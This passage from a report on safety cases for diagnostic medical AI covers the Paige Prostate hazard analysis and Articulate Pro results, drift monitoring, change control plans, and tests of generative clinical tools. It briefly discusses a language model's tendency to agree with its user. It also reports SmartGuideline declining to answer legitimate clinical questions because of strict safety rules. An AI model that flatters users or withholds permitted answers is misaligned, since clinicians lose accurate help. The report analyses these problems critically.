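The top claim of the safety case, G0, is that "sufficient controls are in place" for the risks of deploying Paige Prostate in the hospital. Its context is that hospital and the team's risk matrix. Four claims support it. G1 covers missed cancer, G2 false alarms, G3 the five kinds of partly incorrect output, and G4 late results. Under each claim, the argument matches causes to controls. For instance, the controls for a false negative by the model are testing, user instructions, training and immunohistochemistry (extra stains that help to tell cancer from benign tissue).

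Every claim at the bottom of the diagram has a diamond, which means it is still to be developed. The published argument therefore includes controls but no evidence that any of them works. Jia and colleagues expected that evidence to come from the wider evaluation and the hospital's safety team.

Many of the controls also depend on the pathologist. The team says that its ratings describe the risk before clinicians intervene, yet it rates a late result as negligible because pathologists can work without the system, and H3 as negligible because, in its experience so far, pathologists still find the cancer. In an earlier study of Paige without the tissue map, one pathologist changed a correct diagnosis of cancer to benign after the system flagged the right slide but pointed to benign tissue. The map is a sensible response, and it worked in one case, the 0.6 mm tumour. Jia and colleagues accept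 that the H3 rating would have to change if pathologists stopped searching the rest of the slide.

### The Articulate Pro study

The wider evaluation was Articulate Pro, which ran at Oxford, Bristol, and Coventry and Warwickshire. Browning, Colling and colleagues (2026), in *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*, describe 1,613 cases, of which specialist pathologists reported 1,049 with AI assistance. The study had four phases:

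- 564 cases without AI, as a baseline
- a small pilot, to familiarise the pathologists with the system
- 386 second-read cases at two sites, where pathologists recorded a diagnosis before seeing Paige's output
- 604 concurrent-read cases at all three sites, where they could see the output at any time

Paige's influence is clearest in the second-read phase. When the system and the pathologist disagreed in ways the protocol defined, the pathologist had to order extra stains or ask a colleague. This happened in 142 of the 386 cases. The diagnosis or Grade Group (a five-step scale based on the Gleason score) changed for 21 patients (5.4%), and 19 of these changes were to the grade.

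Local panels of clinicians judged that five changes (1.3%) could have affected treatment. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 3%. Two of the five patients initially had a benign diagnosis. One turned out to have a low-grade cancer, and the other had atypical small acinar proliferation (ASAP), a suspicious but inconclusive finding. The remaining three had a change of grade that altered which treatments their doctors would offer.

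These figures support the claim that second reading with Paige, followed by a check of disagreements, leads to important changes in some reports. They do not show how much of the benefit came from Paige. A second look at 142 cases might have changed some diagnoses however the cases were chosen, and there was no comparison group with a similar review without AI. The figures also do not prove that each change was correct, because the colleague giving a second opinion could see the first pathologist's view and no expert panel decided the final diagnosis.

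The table compares the safety case's four main claims with the study's results.

| Claim | Relevant result | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| G1: Controls for missed cancer are sufficient | In the second-read phase, Paige flagged 291 of the 293 patients with a final diagnosis of cancer | Cancers that Paige and the pathologist both missed |
| G2: Controls for false alarms are sufficient | Paige flagged at least one slide in 22 of 65 benign second-read cases, and pathologists kept the benign diagnosis | Whether any false flag led to a wrong diagnosis of cancer |
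| G3: Controls for partly incorrect output are sufficient | Paige and the pathologist chose the same Grade Group in 167 of 281 cancers | Which grade was right, and how often the marked point or tissue map was wrong |
| G4: Controls for late output are sufficient | The study excluded 14 of 1,660 cases because of problems with the AI platform | How often shorter failures occurred, since nobody recorded them systematically |

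The gap in G1 is the most serious. Browning and colleagues measured Paige's sensitivity against the final report, which the pathologist wrote after seeing Paige's output. If Paige and the pathologist both missed a cancer, the case was counted as a correct benign result. Across the second-read and concurrent phases, 157 cases had no flag and a benign final report, and the protocol did not require anyone to recheck them. Even if a recheck of all 157 had found no cancer, the rate of missed cancer among such cases could be as high as 1.9% at the 95% confidence level.

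Comparing the baseline and concurrent-read phases would not reveal whether assisted pathologists had missed one cancer in 50. Pathologists diagnosed cancer in 72% of baseline cases and 75% of concurrent-read cases, and Browning and colleagues found no significant shift in the mix of diagnoses at any site. But the phases involved different patients, and chance alone could move the difference by about five percentage points either way.

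The grading results cast doubt on one of the safety case's ratings. Jia and colleagues gave H7, a discrepant Gleason score, a medium probability, which they define as something that can happen but not frequently. In the second-read phase, Paige and the pathologist chose different Grade Groups in 114 of 281 cancers (41%). Without the 18 cases that differed only between groups 4 and 5, which seldom affects treatment, the figure is still 34%. "High" would describe this probability better, and the team's matrix rates high probability with moderate severity as a major risk, which the hospital must reduce. However, pathologists often disagree with one another about grades, and the safety case rates individual slides while the study compares whole cases. Even so, the study provides operational data that the original analysis lacked, and somebody should revisit the rating.

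False alarms raise a similar issue. The rate per slide is much lower than 22 in 65, because a patient counts towards the 22 if even one of their many slides is falsely flagged. Yet H2 would be classed as a major risk in the matrix even at medium probability.

With concurrent reading, the share of cases in which pathologists ordered immunohistochemistry fell at all three sites, from 39% to 24%, from 26% to 14% and from 40% to 21%. Browning and colleagues attribute this to greater certainty, and it saves the laboratory work. But the safety case lists these stains as a control for both missed cancer and false alarms. An author who cites the saving as a benefit therefore also has to show that pathologists dropped only the stains they did not need, which the study did not test.

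The title of the University of Oxford's announcement of the results, *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis*, overstates the evidence. The study shows that three hospitals could use the system in routine work and that the system prompted some useful corrections. The study did not follow patients to see whether anyone was harmed.

### When clinicians rely on the system

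A safety case that relies on human checks needs evidence of how people behave once they are used to the system. In Articulate Pro, one pathologist noticed a suspicious spot and considered ordering extra stains but, knowing that Paige's output would follow, recorded the case as benign and waited. The patient turned out to have low-grade cancer. The study counts this as a diagnosis that AI changed, although the pathologist might have ordered the stains if AI had not been available. The initial reports in that phase may therefore not show how carefully pathologists work when they expect no second reader.

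In the published figures for the two sites that completed both phases, Paige's result disagreed with the final diagnosis in 33 of 386 second-read cases (8.5%) but only 15 of 493 concurrent-read cases (3.0%). Disagreement means a suspicious flag in a case with a benign final diagnosis, or no flag in a case with cancer or ASAP. The software was the same in both phases, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

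Pathologists would produce this pattern if they deferred to Paige, or if Paige helped them settle borderline cases correctly. Browning and colleagues also suggest that pathologists may have looked unusually hard in the second-read phase, to avoid AI finding something they had missed. Without an independent diagnosis, nobody can tell which explanation is right.

The pathologists' confidence in unflagged cases is a reason for caution. In the closing survey, all eight respondents agreed that, in most cases, they felt confident a case without a flag would prove to have no cancer or ASAP. They ranked support for a benign diagnosis as the system's most useful function. In the second-read phase, 11 of the 54 cases without a flag had a final diagnosis of cancer (two) or ASAP (nine). The nine ASAP cases reflect a known limitation, because Paige's developers had not trained the system to recognise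 ASAP, but a pathologist who trusted the system could still pass them as benign.

The randomised study of a deliberately biased model, discussed earlier, provides controlled evidence that wrong advice can mislead clinicians. Its numbers do not carry over to pathology. It also measured how clinicians respond when they first meet bad advice, but a hospital also needs to know how they respond after months of mostly good advice.

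The MHRA's evidence on how human oversight changes over time is mainly expert opinion. Its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes TORTUS, a tool that drafts clinical notes, which achieved a precision of 0.989 in real use. Workshop participants expected users to check such an accurate tool less carefully over time, which would make the remaining errors harder to catch. The MHRA concludes that human oversight may be inadequate as a "fixed" safety control and that manufacturers should monitor how it changes.

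A safety case can understate risk if it assumes that the pathologist's errors and the system's errors are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that a pathologist working alone misses 3% of cancers, the system misses 1%, and the pathologist accepts every correct flag. If their errors are independent, both miss three cancers in 10,000. If the pathologist only skims unflagged slides and overlooks half of the cancers there, both miss 50 in 10,000. Patients are still better off than with the pathologist alone, who would miss 300, but a safety case that multiplied the two error rates would understate the risk of a missed cancer by a factor of about 17.

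Hospitals can gather better evidence of how attentively pathologists review slides when using AI. The MHRA report mentions review time and the extent of users' edits as indirect signs of attention. A pathology department could record how long pathologists spend on unflagged slides and whether they examine each slide before revealing the AI's prediction. Paige hides its prediction until the pathologist clicks a button, which protects independent judgement only if the pathologist looks at the slide first. The most direct test would be to insert known cancers that the system had missed into a supervised set of cases and count how many the pathologists found.

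Reliance on a tool can also weaken other checks in the pathway. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (Royal College of Radiologists, 2026) gives an illustrative case in which a radiographer notices an abnormality on a child's brain scan but tells nobody, assuming that the triage tool will flag it, although the tool was designed only for adults. An assurance argument that counts the radiographer as a safeguard would need to show that radiographers still act as one after the tool is introduced.

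### Drift when the diagnosis comes late

Drift is a change over time in a model's inputs or performance, and it can occur even when the model stays the same. In another of the College's cases, a hospital upgraded the software on its mammography machines. The AI system's recall rate tripled, and the system flagged nearly half of all women screened. A new threshold for images from the upgraded machines corrected the problem.

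The hospital could see that fault quickly because the number of flags rose sharply. A rise in missed disease is much harder to see. In the imaging service, a model with 98% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags about 2,880 of 20,000 scans a year. If its sensitivity fell to 90%, it would flag about 2,800, a difference that chance alone could produce even over a full year. Yet the model would miss 100 urgent scans instead of 20, and with the same staff checks, 25 patients would suffer a harmful delay instead of five.

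*Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* recommends a safety requirement specifically for drift. When the model is given unfamiliar data, it should either still make usable predictions or raise a warning. A team could test this with scans from a new machine. The warning would not help with a change in how common a disease is, because each scan could still look familiar.

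A hospital needs the true diagnosis to measure sensitivity. The Royal College of Radiologists recommends using pathology results or the patient's final outcome where possible, and otherwise the radiologist's report or later imaging. The simple version of its sample audit for collapsed lung reviews only the X-rays that the AI flagged, so it measures how many flags were right but cannot find missed cases. The fuller version compares the AI's results with the radiologists' reports, which reveals cases that only one of them missed.

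Neither version finds a patient whom both the staff and the system missed. The College suggests that a rise in the rate of disagreement from 3% to 8% over two audits should prompt a review. But disagreement falls if staff start to defer to the system, as it did between the phases of Articulate Pro, so a sharp fall should also prompt a review.

It may take years to find out whether a prostate biopsy was read correctly, and sometimes this is never known. If a man has his prostate removed, the laboratory can compare the biopsy with a much larger specimen. A man with a benign report usually keeps his prostate, and if cancer appears later, nobody may know whether it was present in the original sample. Most feedback therefore comes from patients with confirmed disease, although the errors that matter most occur among patients without a confirmed diagnosis.

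A random recheck can fill part of this gap. A pathologist who has seen neither Paige's output nor the first report would examine cases that both had called benign. Finding no cancer in 299 of them would support the claim that fewer than 1% contain a missed cancer, with 95% confidence. The hospital that contributed most to Articulate Pro handles about 1,000 prostate biopsies a year, and about 18% of its concurrent-read cases were benign with no flag. If it rechecked every such case, it would take about 20 months to reach 299. The three hospitals together could do it in about seven.

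Some diseases are too rare even for pooled checks. One product in the MHRA programme, Eye2Gene, helps to identify inherited eye diseases, which affect few patients and for which genetic tests often give no clear answer. The MHRA warns that a statistically detectable change in such a setting may have no clinical importance. Conversely, a clinically important change may be hard to detect in a small sample. Octopath, a system that looks for cancer on tissue slides, had a sensitivity of about 91% that varied noticeably from week to week, according to its case study because of changes in the patients. With 50 positive cases in a week, chance alone would often move such a figure anywhere between 83% and 99%. A weekly alarm set at 88% would therefore go off repeatedly by chance. An alarm set low enough to avoid this could let real harm continue for months, so the hospital has to decide in advance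 how long it can tolerate an undetected fault.

### Manufacturer and hospital

The manufacturer knows how the model works and can collect reports from many hospitals, so it may notice a pattern in errors that look isolated at each one. The hospital has the patients' later results and knows when it has bought a new scanner or changed its referrals. Neither can monitor the model well alone. Under the NHS guidance, they should divide the work explicitly, and the hospital should demand clear evidence from any manufacturer that says it can monitor safe operation without the hospital's input.

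In Britain, manufacturers have a legal duty of surveillance and hospitals monitor the tools locally. In March 2026 a minister confirmed that local NHS organisations are responsible for monitoring AI tools in their services (Parallel Parliament, *NHS*, 2026). The government had made no single central assessment of the support those organisations have for this. The Royal College of Radiologists advises each department to name a responsible person, and to ask its supplier what performance data it provides and whether it collects incident reports from all its sites.

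The prostate system shows why the division needs detail. Paige can take responsibility for the detection model, but the hospital's IT staff built the contextual launch, so the hospital has to supply the evidence that results reach the right patient. Paige also fixes the model's threshold for every site. The mammography team was able to adjust its threshold, but a hospital that found the prostate system missing too many cancers could not. It could report the problem, add its own checks or stop using the system.

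Stopping the system is a safe response only while the hospital can manage without it. Jia and colleagues rate late output as a negligible hazard because pathologists can report without AI. At one site in Articulate Pro, average turnaround was about 30 hours shorter with concurrent reading than at baseline. If a hospital reduced its staff or laboratory capacity because of that saving, losing the system would delay diagnoses, and the negligible rating would no longer hold.

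## Updated models and generative models

The argument patterns assume that developers train a model on labelled examples for a defined task and do not change it afterwards. In practice, manufacturers retrain their models and hospitals replace their scanners, and these changes can make existing evidence out of date. Some newer products also answer clinical questions in text, using large language models that were not trained for one clinical task. Some of the evidence may be hard to obtain for these generative models.

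### What survives an update

Retraining produces a new model, even if most of the data stay the same. Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues point out in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2023) that developers may be unable to predict how even a small change in the development data will affect a model. Under current practice, developers would have to repeat the whole of AMLAS and write a new safety case.

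Some of the old evidence is still useful, however. The table shows what an author could keep after three common changes, at the six claim points of the 2020 pattern and in the argument about integration.

| Part of the argument | Retrained model, same clinic | New scanner, same model | New hospital, same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating environment | Keep, if the clinic has not changed | Revise the description of the images | Write a new description |
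| ML safety requirements | Keep, if staff catch as many of the new model's misses | Add the scanner to the robustness requirements | Recalculate for local patients and staff |
| Development data | Keep the evidence on old data, add evidence on new data | Check that the data are still relevant | Check relevance to local patients and scanners |
| Learned model | Justify the new training and choice of model | Keep the development record, reopen the robustness claim | Keep the development record, reopen the robustness claim |
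| Test data | Reuse only if representative and still hidden from developers | Collect scans from the new machine | Collect local cases |
| Verification results | Repeat every test | Keep for the old scanner, test the new one | Keep as background, test locally |
| Integration | Repeat the tests with the new software | Test the route from the new scanner | Start again |

An unchanged model is no guarantee that its test results still apply, as the retinal system's failure on the Spectralis showed.

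A retrained model can also match the old one's sensitivity but miss different patients. Suppose the invented imaging service's old and new models each miss 20 of the same 1,000 urgent scans, but share only five of those misses. The new model misses 15 patients whom the old one would have found. Staff may have learned to look carefully at the kinds of scan the old model often missed, so the service would also have to measure again whether staff catch 75% of the new model's misses.

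Frequent updates also increase the need for test data. The service needs about eight weeks to collect the 149 urgent scans for a no-miss test, so it can test at most six updates a year on fresh cases. If all six had a sensitivity just below the required 98%, each would have about a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passed would be about 26%.

### Transfer assurance

Picardi and colleagues' proposal borrows from transfer learning, in which developers keep part of a trained network fixed and retrain the rest. In transfer assurance, they would similarly keep part of the safety case and reassess the rest. The process has three stages:

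1. During initial development, the team follows AMLAS and then looks through the finished safety case for conditions that would invalidate it if they changed. It builds a monitor for each one.
2. When a monitor raises an alert, or a developer wants to improve the model, people assess the effect on the safety case and record their reasoning in a change impact report. They may restrict how the system is used instead of retraining the model.
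3. If the model does need retraining, the team plans the retraining so that as much of the assurance work as possible stays valid. It repeats only the affected AMLAS activities, then updates the safety case and the monitors.

One example is a speech recogniser whose safety case states that it was trained on adult voices. The corresponding monitor would detect voices that are not adult. Similarly, a hospital using a model trained on adults' scans could check each patient's age in the record.

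The retinal system shows how much work the approach might save. De Fauw and colleagues retrained only the segmentation network for the Spectralis, so an author could keep the evidence about the classification network's labels and training, and focus on the added scans and the retrained network. But the classification network now receives maps from a different source, so its referrals need a new test even though its weights are the same. A hospital that used both scanners would also need new results for the Topcon, in case retraining had made the system worse there.

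Picardi and colleagues present a concept that they have not tested on a real safety case. They acknowledge that they have no strategy yet for partly assuring a model that learns incrementally. No guidance exists on whether a team that finds poor performance in one subgroup should gather more data, relabel its existing data or narrow the claim. For now, transfer assurance can justify keeping records of how developers built the unchanged parts, but not skipping tests of the complete system.

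### Change plans that a regulator approves in advance

In the United States, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan to ask the FDA to approve future updates along with the device. The law firm Akin Gump's *FDA Finalizes PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2024) lists the three parts of a plan: the intended modifications; the method for developing, validating and introducing them; and an assessment of their impact. The FDA first described the idea in a 2019 white paper.

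Changes to an approved device generally require a further submission. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the manufacturer can skip this step if the change is consistent with the device's predetermined change control plan and the device remains safe and effective. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans in December 2024 and another final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the following August. The guidance, which is not binding, also covers labelling, quality systems and the modifications that still need a new submission, according to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025).

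Dabek and colleagues studied AI-enabled devices from 2023 to 2025 and found that most manufacturers did not use change plans, according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

A change plan would suit an assurance argument because it sets the test before anyone sees the result. For the imaging service, a plan might allow retraining on scans from a new machine if the updated model misses no more than two of 313 urgent cases from that machine and still passes the same test on the old cases. The plan would not cover the hospital's side of the argument, so hospital staff would still need to check local connections after an update, such as the link that matches Paige Prostate's results to patients, even if a regulator had approved the update in advance.

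Britain is at an earlier stage. In its 2026 programme report, the MHRA recommended developing guidance on change plans, including the limits on what a plan can cover. It wants the acceptance thresholds in these plans to reflect clinical importance as well as statistical significance. As part of the MHRA's AI Airlock programme, NHS England has explored a change plan for a language-model tool that summarises patient records for discharge. The NHS's *Exploring the future of medical device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock* describes the aim as more frequent and rapid updates.

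### Why generative models are harder to fit

Paterson and colleagues state in a footnote that AMLAS mainly covers traditional components, such as image classifiers, and not generative models. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why it is hard to make a safety case for a generative model. Developers discover many of the model's capabilities only after training it, and often have no stable reference answer to test it against. The company that owns the model may also update it without notice, so a product built on it can change even if the product's manufacturer does nothing.

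The task is the first placeholder that becomes hard to fill, because a language model's output isn't limited to a fixed set of choices like the retinal system's four referral options. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) describes how the company behind TORTUS, the note-drafting tool discussed earlier, examined how often its drafts went beyond documentation. A tool that adds a diagnosis nobody mentioned has started to influence clinical decisions and may belong in a higher regulatory class.

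In real consultations, 2.9% of the text chunks in TORTUS notes drifted out of scope, and a filter for hallucinations (plausible but false or unsupported statements) reduced this to 1.3%. The filter did better in simulated tests, where the rate fell from 2.2% to 0.3%. If a note had 20 chunks and the drift occurred at random, a rate of 1.3% per chunk would affect about 23% of notes. A safety case for such a product therefore needs requirements on what the model must not do, with a limit per note or per patient.

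A text answer is also harder to score than a referral. A referral can be judged right or wrong from the patient's records, but a paragraph on possible diagnoses can name the right disease while leaving out a dangerous alternative and recommending an unnecessary test. Clinicians have to agree beforehand which of these errors matter, and the Philips pilot showed how much two radiologists can differ when they score text.

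A manufacturer that rents another company's language model usually has no data generation log for it, so it may be unable to describe the training data at all in its safety case. It may also be unable to tell whether the training data included the test cases, for instance from a published set of exam questions. If it did, the test cases are not independent verification data. The safest remedy is to test the model on new cases that have never been online.

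A language model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose a model always answers 190 of 200 test questions correctly but gets each of the other ten wrong in one run out of ten. Asking every question once will reveal one error on average and miss most of the unreliable questions. Asking each question many times would reveal them, and the requirement could then limit how often the answer to any single question is dangerously wrong.

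### What the AI Airlock found

The AI Airlock pilot examined two of these problems, hallucination and variable output, using AutoMedica's product SmartGuideline. SmartGuideline answers clinicians' questions, including questions about diagnosis and referral, from a national drug reference and guidelines by NICE, which issues national clinical guidance in England. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software finds relevant passages and the language model then writes an answer from them.

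Doctors received questions drawn from these sources and answered them with either SmartGuideline or ChatGPT-4o, without knowing which. Human evaluators checked the answers for hallucinations and counted the times a system gave no answer.

| Test | System | Responses checked | Hallucinations | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | SmartGuideline | 413 | 0 | 35 (8.5%) |
| Early version | ChatGPT-4o | 80 | 6 (7.5%) | 0 |
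| Later version | SmartGuideline | 436 | 0 | 5 (1.1%) |
| Later version | ChatGPT-4o | 436 | 23 (5.3%) | 3 (0.7%) |

These results are good evidence that retrieval reduces hallucinations on questions that the guidelines cover. The later version had none in 436 responses, but its true rate could still be as high as about 0.7% at the 95% confidence level. The comparison also slightly overstates SmartGuideline's advantage, because only seven of ChatGPT-4o's 23 hallucinations involved false facts. The others concerned sources, such as citing the wrong guideline. ChatGPT-4o is also an old model, so the gap may not apply to current ones.

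Strict safety rules made the early version fail to answer more often. Even the later version gave no answer when asked for the "referral criteria" for a leg ulcer, although it listed the signs that a patient with one needs referral. AutoMedica gave missing answers the lowest severity score, on the grounds that a clinician cannot act on information that isn't there. That score is too low if a busy doctor then relies on memory. Neither count includes true answers that leave out a warning, which could be more dangerous than no answer because the doctor has no reason to look further.

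To test repeatability, AutoMedica asked SmartGuideline 1,000 questions ten times each. Two measures of shared wording averaged 0.58 and 0.69, where identical answers would score 1, and two measures of similar meaning averaged 94% and 97%. The wording therefore varied, although the MHRA describes the outputs as deterministic. The high similarity of meaning is reassuring on average, but two answers that differ only in recommending 5 mg or 50 mg of a drug could also score highly. For a safety case, it would be more useful to count the questions whose ten answers would lead to different treatment.

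Retrieval partly solves the problem of unknown training data, since anyone can inspect the guidelines. However, faults in the guidelines carry over into the answers. Among GP trainees who rated some of the answers, 28% saw potential for bias, mostly because they felt that the guidelines did not always represent diverse populations.

### Two proposed extensions

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a wider argument that covers both narrow and general-purpose models. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The argument is balanced because it weighs safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness, and integrated because it connects the technical and social sides of a system. It is grounded in established safety practice, including attention to context and effort in proportion to risk.

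For a diagnostic chatbot, this would give an author a place to argue about hazards from unexpected capabilities or open-ended use. To provide the missing evidence, the author would still need a reference standard for text answers and a test of repeatability.

*Alignment Plausibility* (Williams, Zannone and Mateen, 2026) is more specific about generative models. It starts from how society comes to trust a therapist, through professional codes, training and supervision. A developer would similarly have to show that it has specified the values the system should follow, trained the model towards them, and set up oversight that can detect drift and gradual harm. The name comes from biological plausibility, the requirement that a new treatment or test should have a credible mechanism.

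A safety case for an AI system can rest on the claim that the system is incapable of harm, that outside controls prevent harm, or that people can trust the system not to cause it. Williams and colleagues use the trust argument because a chatbot that discusses mental health is clearly capable of harm, and filters that check single messages miss damage that builds up over months. In diagnosis, this approach could help with a model's tendency to agree with its user. The developer could specify that the model should question a doctor's working diagnosis when the findings contradict it, then test this by adding wrong suggestions to cases the model normally gets right.

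Williams and colleagues consider their three claims together sufficient to support trust, but this seems doubtful for diagnosis. A model could follow the right values and still lack the skill to recognise a cancer. An assurance case would need a separate claim about accuracy, supported by the kind of testing that AMLAS requires. Williams and colleagues also accept that the science of measuring alignment is far less mature than the physiology behind biological plausibility. They see this as a reason to adopt the standard now, because doing so would put pressure on developers to build the methods.

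Neither proposal has yet produced a published safety case for a real diagnostic product. Habli and colleagues illustrate the BIG argument with examples, and Williams and colleagues' assurance case is for TheraGPT, a fictional therapy chatbot. Lee and colleagues tried their own safety-case templates on a real but non-medical system, which evaluates tenders for government contracts.

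## Who reviews the argument, and how well review works

A safety argument protects patients only if someone who can delay or refuse deployment reads it critically. Neither the American nor the European rules for diagnostic AI require such an argument. England's standards require one, but the people who approve it usually work for the company or hospital that wrote it.

### England's clinical safety standards

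England has two clinical safety standards for health IT. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 applies to the hospitals and other organisations that use their products. Each requires a hazard log, which lists hazards with their risks and controls, and a clinical safety case report, which argues from the log that the system is safe enough for its purpose. Both standards have covered medical devices since 2018, so they apply to most diagnostic models. NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018) records this change for DCB0160.

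A manufacturer can reuse one safety case for every customer, but each hospital has to write its own because hospitals can connect the same product differently, as three NHS trusts did with the prostate system. The manufacturer must share its safety case report with the hospital. Shahidipour (2026), in *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971*, contrasts this with ISO 14971, the international risk management standard for medical devices, under which a manufacturer can keep its risk files private.

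According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, health and care bodies must "have regard to" the current versions of the two standards, meaning they must take them seriously but can depart from them for good reason. This duty is weaker than people often imply by calling the standards a legal requirement. Parliament has since strengthened the underlying law, which since July 2025 has allowed standards that these bodies "must comply" with and since February 2026 has allowed standards that also bind IT suppliers. NHS England expects future versions to use these powers.

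The standards are under revision. In a consultation that closed on 11 September 2026, NHS England asked whether they should apply to medical devices, whether low-risk products should face fewer requirements, and whether the implementation guidance should extend to AI. The first question matters most for diagnostic models, because if the revised standards exclude devices, most of these models will fall only under device regulation, which requires risk management but no explicit safety argument.

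Before the consultation, NHS England held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers, safety officers and other experts. All of the groups wanted to keep mandatory requirements and found gaps in what the standards cover, including the governance of AI. They also considered current enforcement insufficient. Many participants work with the standards professionally, so their support for keeping them is unsurprising. Their criticism of enforcement is more informative, and hospital data support it.

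### How many safety cases exist

For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025. The 178 that gave figures reported 14,747 deployments of digital technology. Among the deployments with data on assurance, 17% had both safety case reports and 70% had neither. In the median NHS trust, about a quarter of deployments had both. Nobody knew these figures before because no central body monitors compliance.

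The survey covers all digital tools that fall under the standards, from patient records to apps, and does not separate out diagnostic AI. Organisations also seem to have interpreted the question in different ways. Of 134 hospital and community trusts, 21 reported ten technologies or fewer, which is hard to believe of a modern hospital. Oskrochi and colleagues conclude that more than 10,000 technologies lack documented assurance. They appear to have applied the 70% to all 14,747 deployments, although they could calculate full compliance only for organisations that accounted for 9,292 of them.

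Even so, the gap is too large for these uncertainties to explain. Organisations with more technologies also seem to have fully assured a smaller proportion of them, because the average organisation had fully assured 35% of its technologies, while the overall share was only 17%. The survey counted reports without judging them, so the share of technologies with a convincing argument is probably even lower.

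Lack of staff is one likely reason. Both standards require a clinical safety officer, a registered health or care professional who oversees the risk management and signs off the system as safe to use. BMJ Group describes a follow-up analysis that found an average of one full-time-equivalent officer per organisation. With 14,848 technologies in 211 organisations, that officer would be responsible for about 70. In a working year of 220 days, the officer could spend about three days on each technology, reading the manufacturer's case, writing the hospital's own and keeping it up to date.

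### The United States, Europe and the international standard

In the United States, the FDA asks for a safety argument mainly for infusion pumps, which deliver drugs and fluids to patients. It received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving these pumps between 2005 and 2009. Its December 2014 guidance recommends that manufacturers include an assurance case when they apply to sell a new pump. *A PRISMA-Driven Bibliometric Analysis of the Scientific Literature on Assurance Case Patterns* (Odu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the FDA as recommending assurance cases for medical devices in general, which goes further than the pump guidance does.

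In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA asks for much of the evidence that an assurance argument would use, including a risk assessment, a description of the model and its data, test results for different groups of patients, and information about monitoring. It does not ask the manufacturer to connect these items in an argument. The manufacturer of a diagnostic model can therefore leave more of the reasoning to the agency's reviewers than a pump manufacturer, which has to explain why its evidence is enough.

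In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation requires technical documentation on a device's design, risks, tests and clinical evidence. The manufacturer has to justify how it meets each general safety requirement that applies. An independent organisation called a notified body reviews the documentation for most diagnostic software. The AI Act also requires documentation of matters such as training data, human oversight and accuracy, which manufacturers can put in the same file. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these duties to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as August 2028.

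A European reviewer therefore receives a justification for each requirement, but no single argument that meeting them all makes the model safe in a particular clinic. A company could add such an argument without replacing this documentation. Sujan and Habli (2021) point out in *Safety cases for digital health innovations* that regulators who use safety cases still expect a company to follow relevant standards or justify not doing so.

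ISO's *Health software and health IT systems safety, effectiveness and security* (2025), a voluntary international specification, offers a common format for these arguments. It requires anyone who follows it to state a goal, justify it, provide evidence and link the evidence to the goal with an argument. It uses GSN and has an optional annex with a pattern for AI. It also explains that manufacturers and hospitals need different arguments because a manufacturer can declare assumptions about where its product will be used, while a hospital can assume much less and has to show that its own setting is suitable.

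The specification defines "confidence" as a proposition that is either true or false, which is how the GSN standard defines a claim. This definition doesn't help readers judge how sure to be of that proposition.

### How a reviewer works through an argument

In 2007, Tim Kelly, who developed much of GSN at York, described a review in four stages. The reviewer makes sure they understand the argument, checks its structure, asks whether each step in the reasoning gives enough support, and finally tries to defeat the argument. The invented X-ray argument used to introduce GSN, in which a model flags collapsed lungs so that radiologists read those X-rays first, shows what a reviewer can find at each stage.

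To check comprehension, the reviewer finds the top claim and the evidence and restates the reasoning in a sentence or two. Here the summary would be "The model is good enough to order the queue because it finds at least 90% of collapsed lungs on both fixed and portable machines." If the author disagrees with this summary, one of them has misunderstood the argument and there is no point in continuing the review.

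The structural check includes checking whether every goal is a claim, whether any placeholders remain, and whether each branch ends in evidence or carries the diamond that marks it as unfinished. Software can do most of this. The X-ray argument passes because both of its lowest goals have test results beneath them. These checks are quick and give definite answers, so a reviewer with little time may be tempted to stop there.

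For the third step, the reviewer asks of each link whether the claim above could be false even if everything below it were true. The X-ray argument has two weaknesses of this kind:

- Its definition of "well enough" mentions only sensitivity. A model that flagged every X-ray would satisfy the argument and leave the queue in its original order. The hospital measured a specificity of 85%, but no claim in the argument uses that result.
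- The context lists two portable machines, but the argument treats them as one type. The model found 138 of 150 collapsed lungs on portable X-rays. If it found 74 of 75 on one machine and 64 of 75 on the other, its sensitivity on the second would be only 85%.

In the last step, the reviewer looks for evidence against the claim, such as incident reports, published failures of similar models, or cases that the developers excluded. For collapsed lungs, an obvious suspicion is that the model uses the shortcut described earlier and recognises the chest drain instead of the disease. Suppose 100 of the 150 portable X-rays show a drain and the model detects the collapsed lung in all 100. The diagram and the test report would look the same, but the model would then have found only 38 of the other 50, a sensitivity of 76% in the patients who still need treatment.

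The reviewer can discover this only with access to the individual results and images. ISO requires assurance cases to be accessible to everyone with a stake in them, and warns against including proprietary information that would restrict circulation. A manufacturer could follow that advice by leaving out the detailed results, but the case would then be harder to challenge.

### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod safety case

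Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People whose task is to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and discount the rest. She preferred analyses designed to find ways the system could be unsafe.

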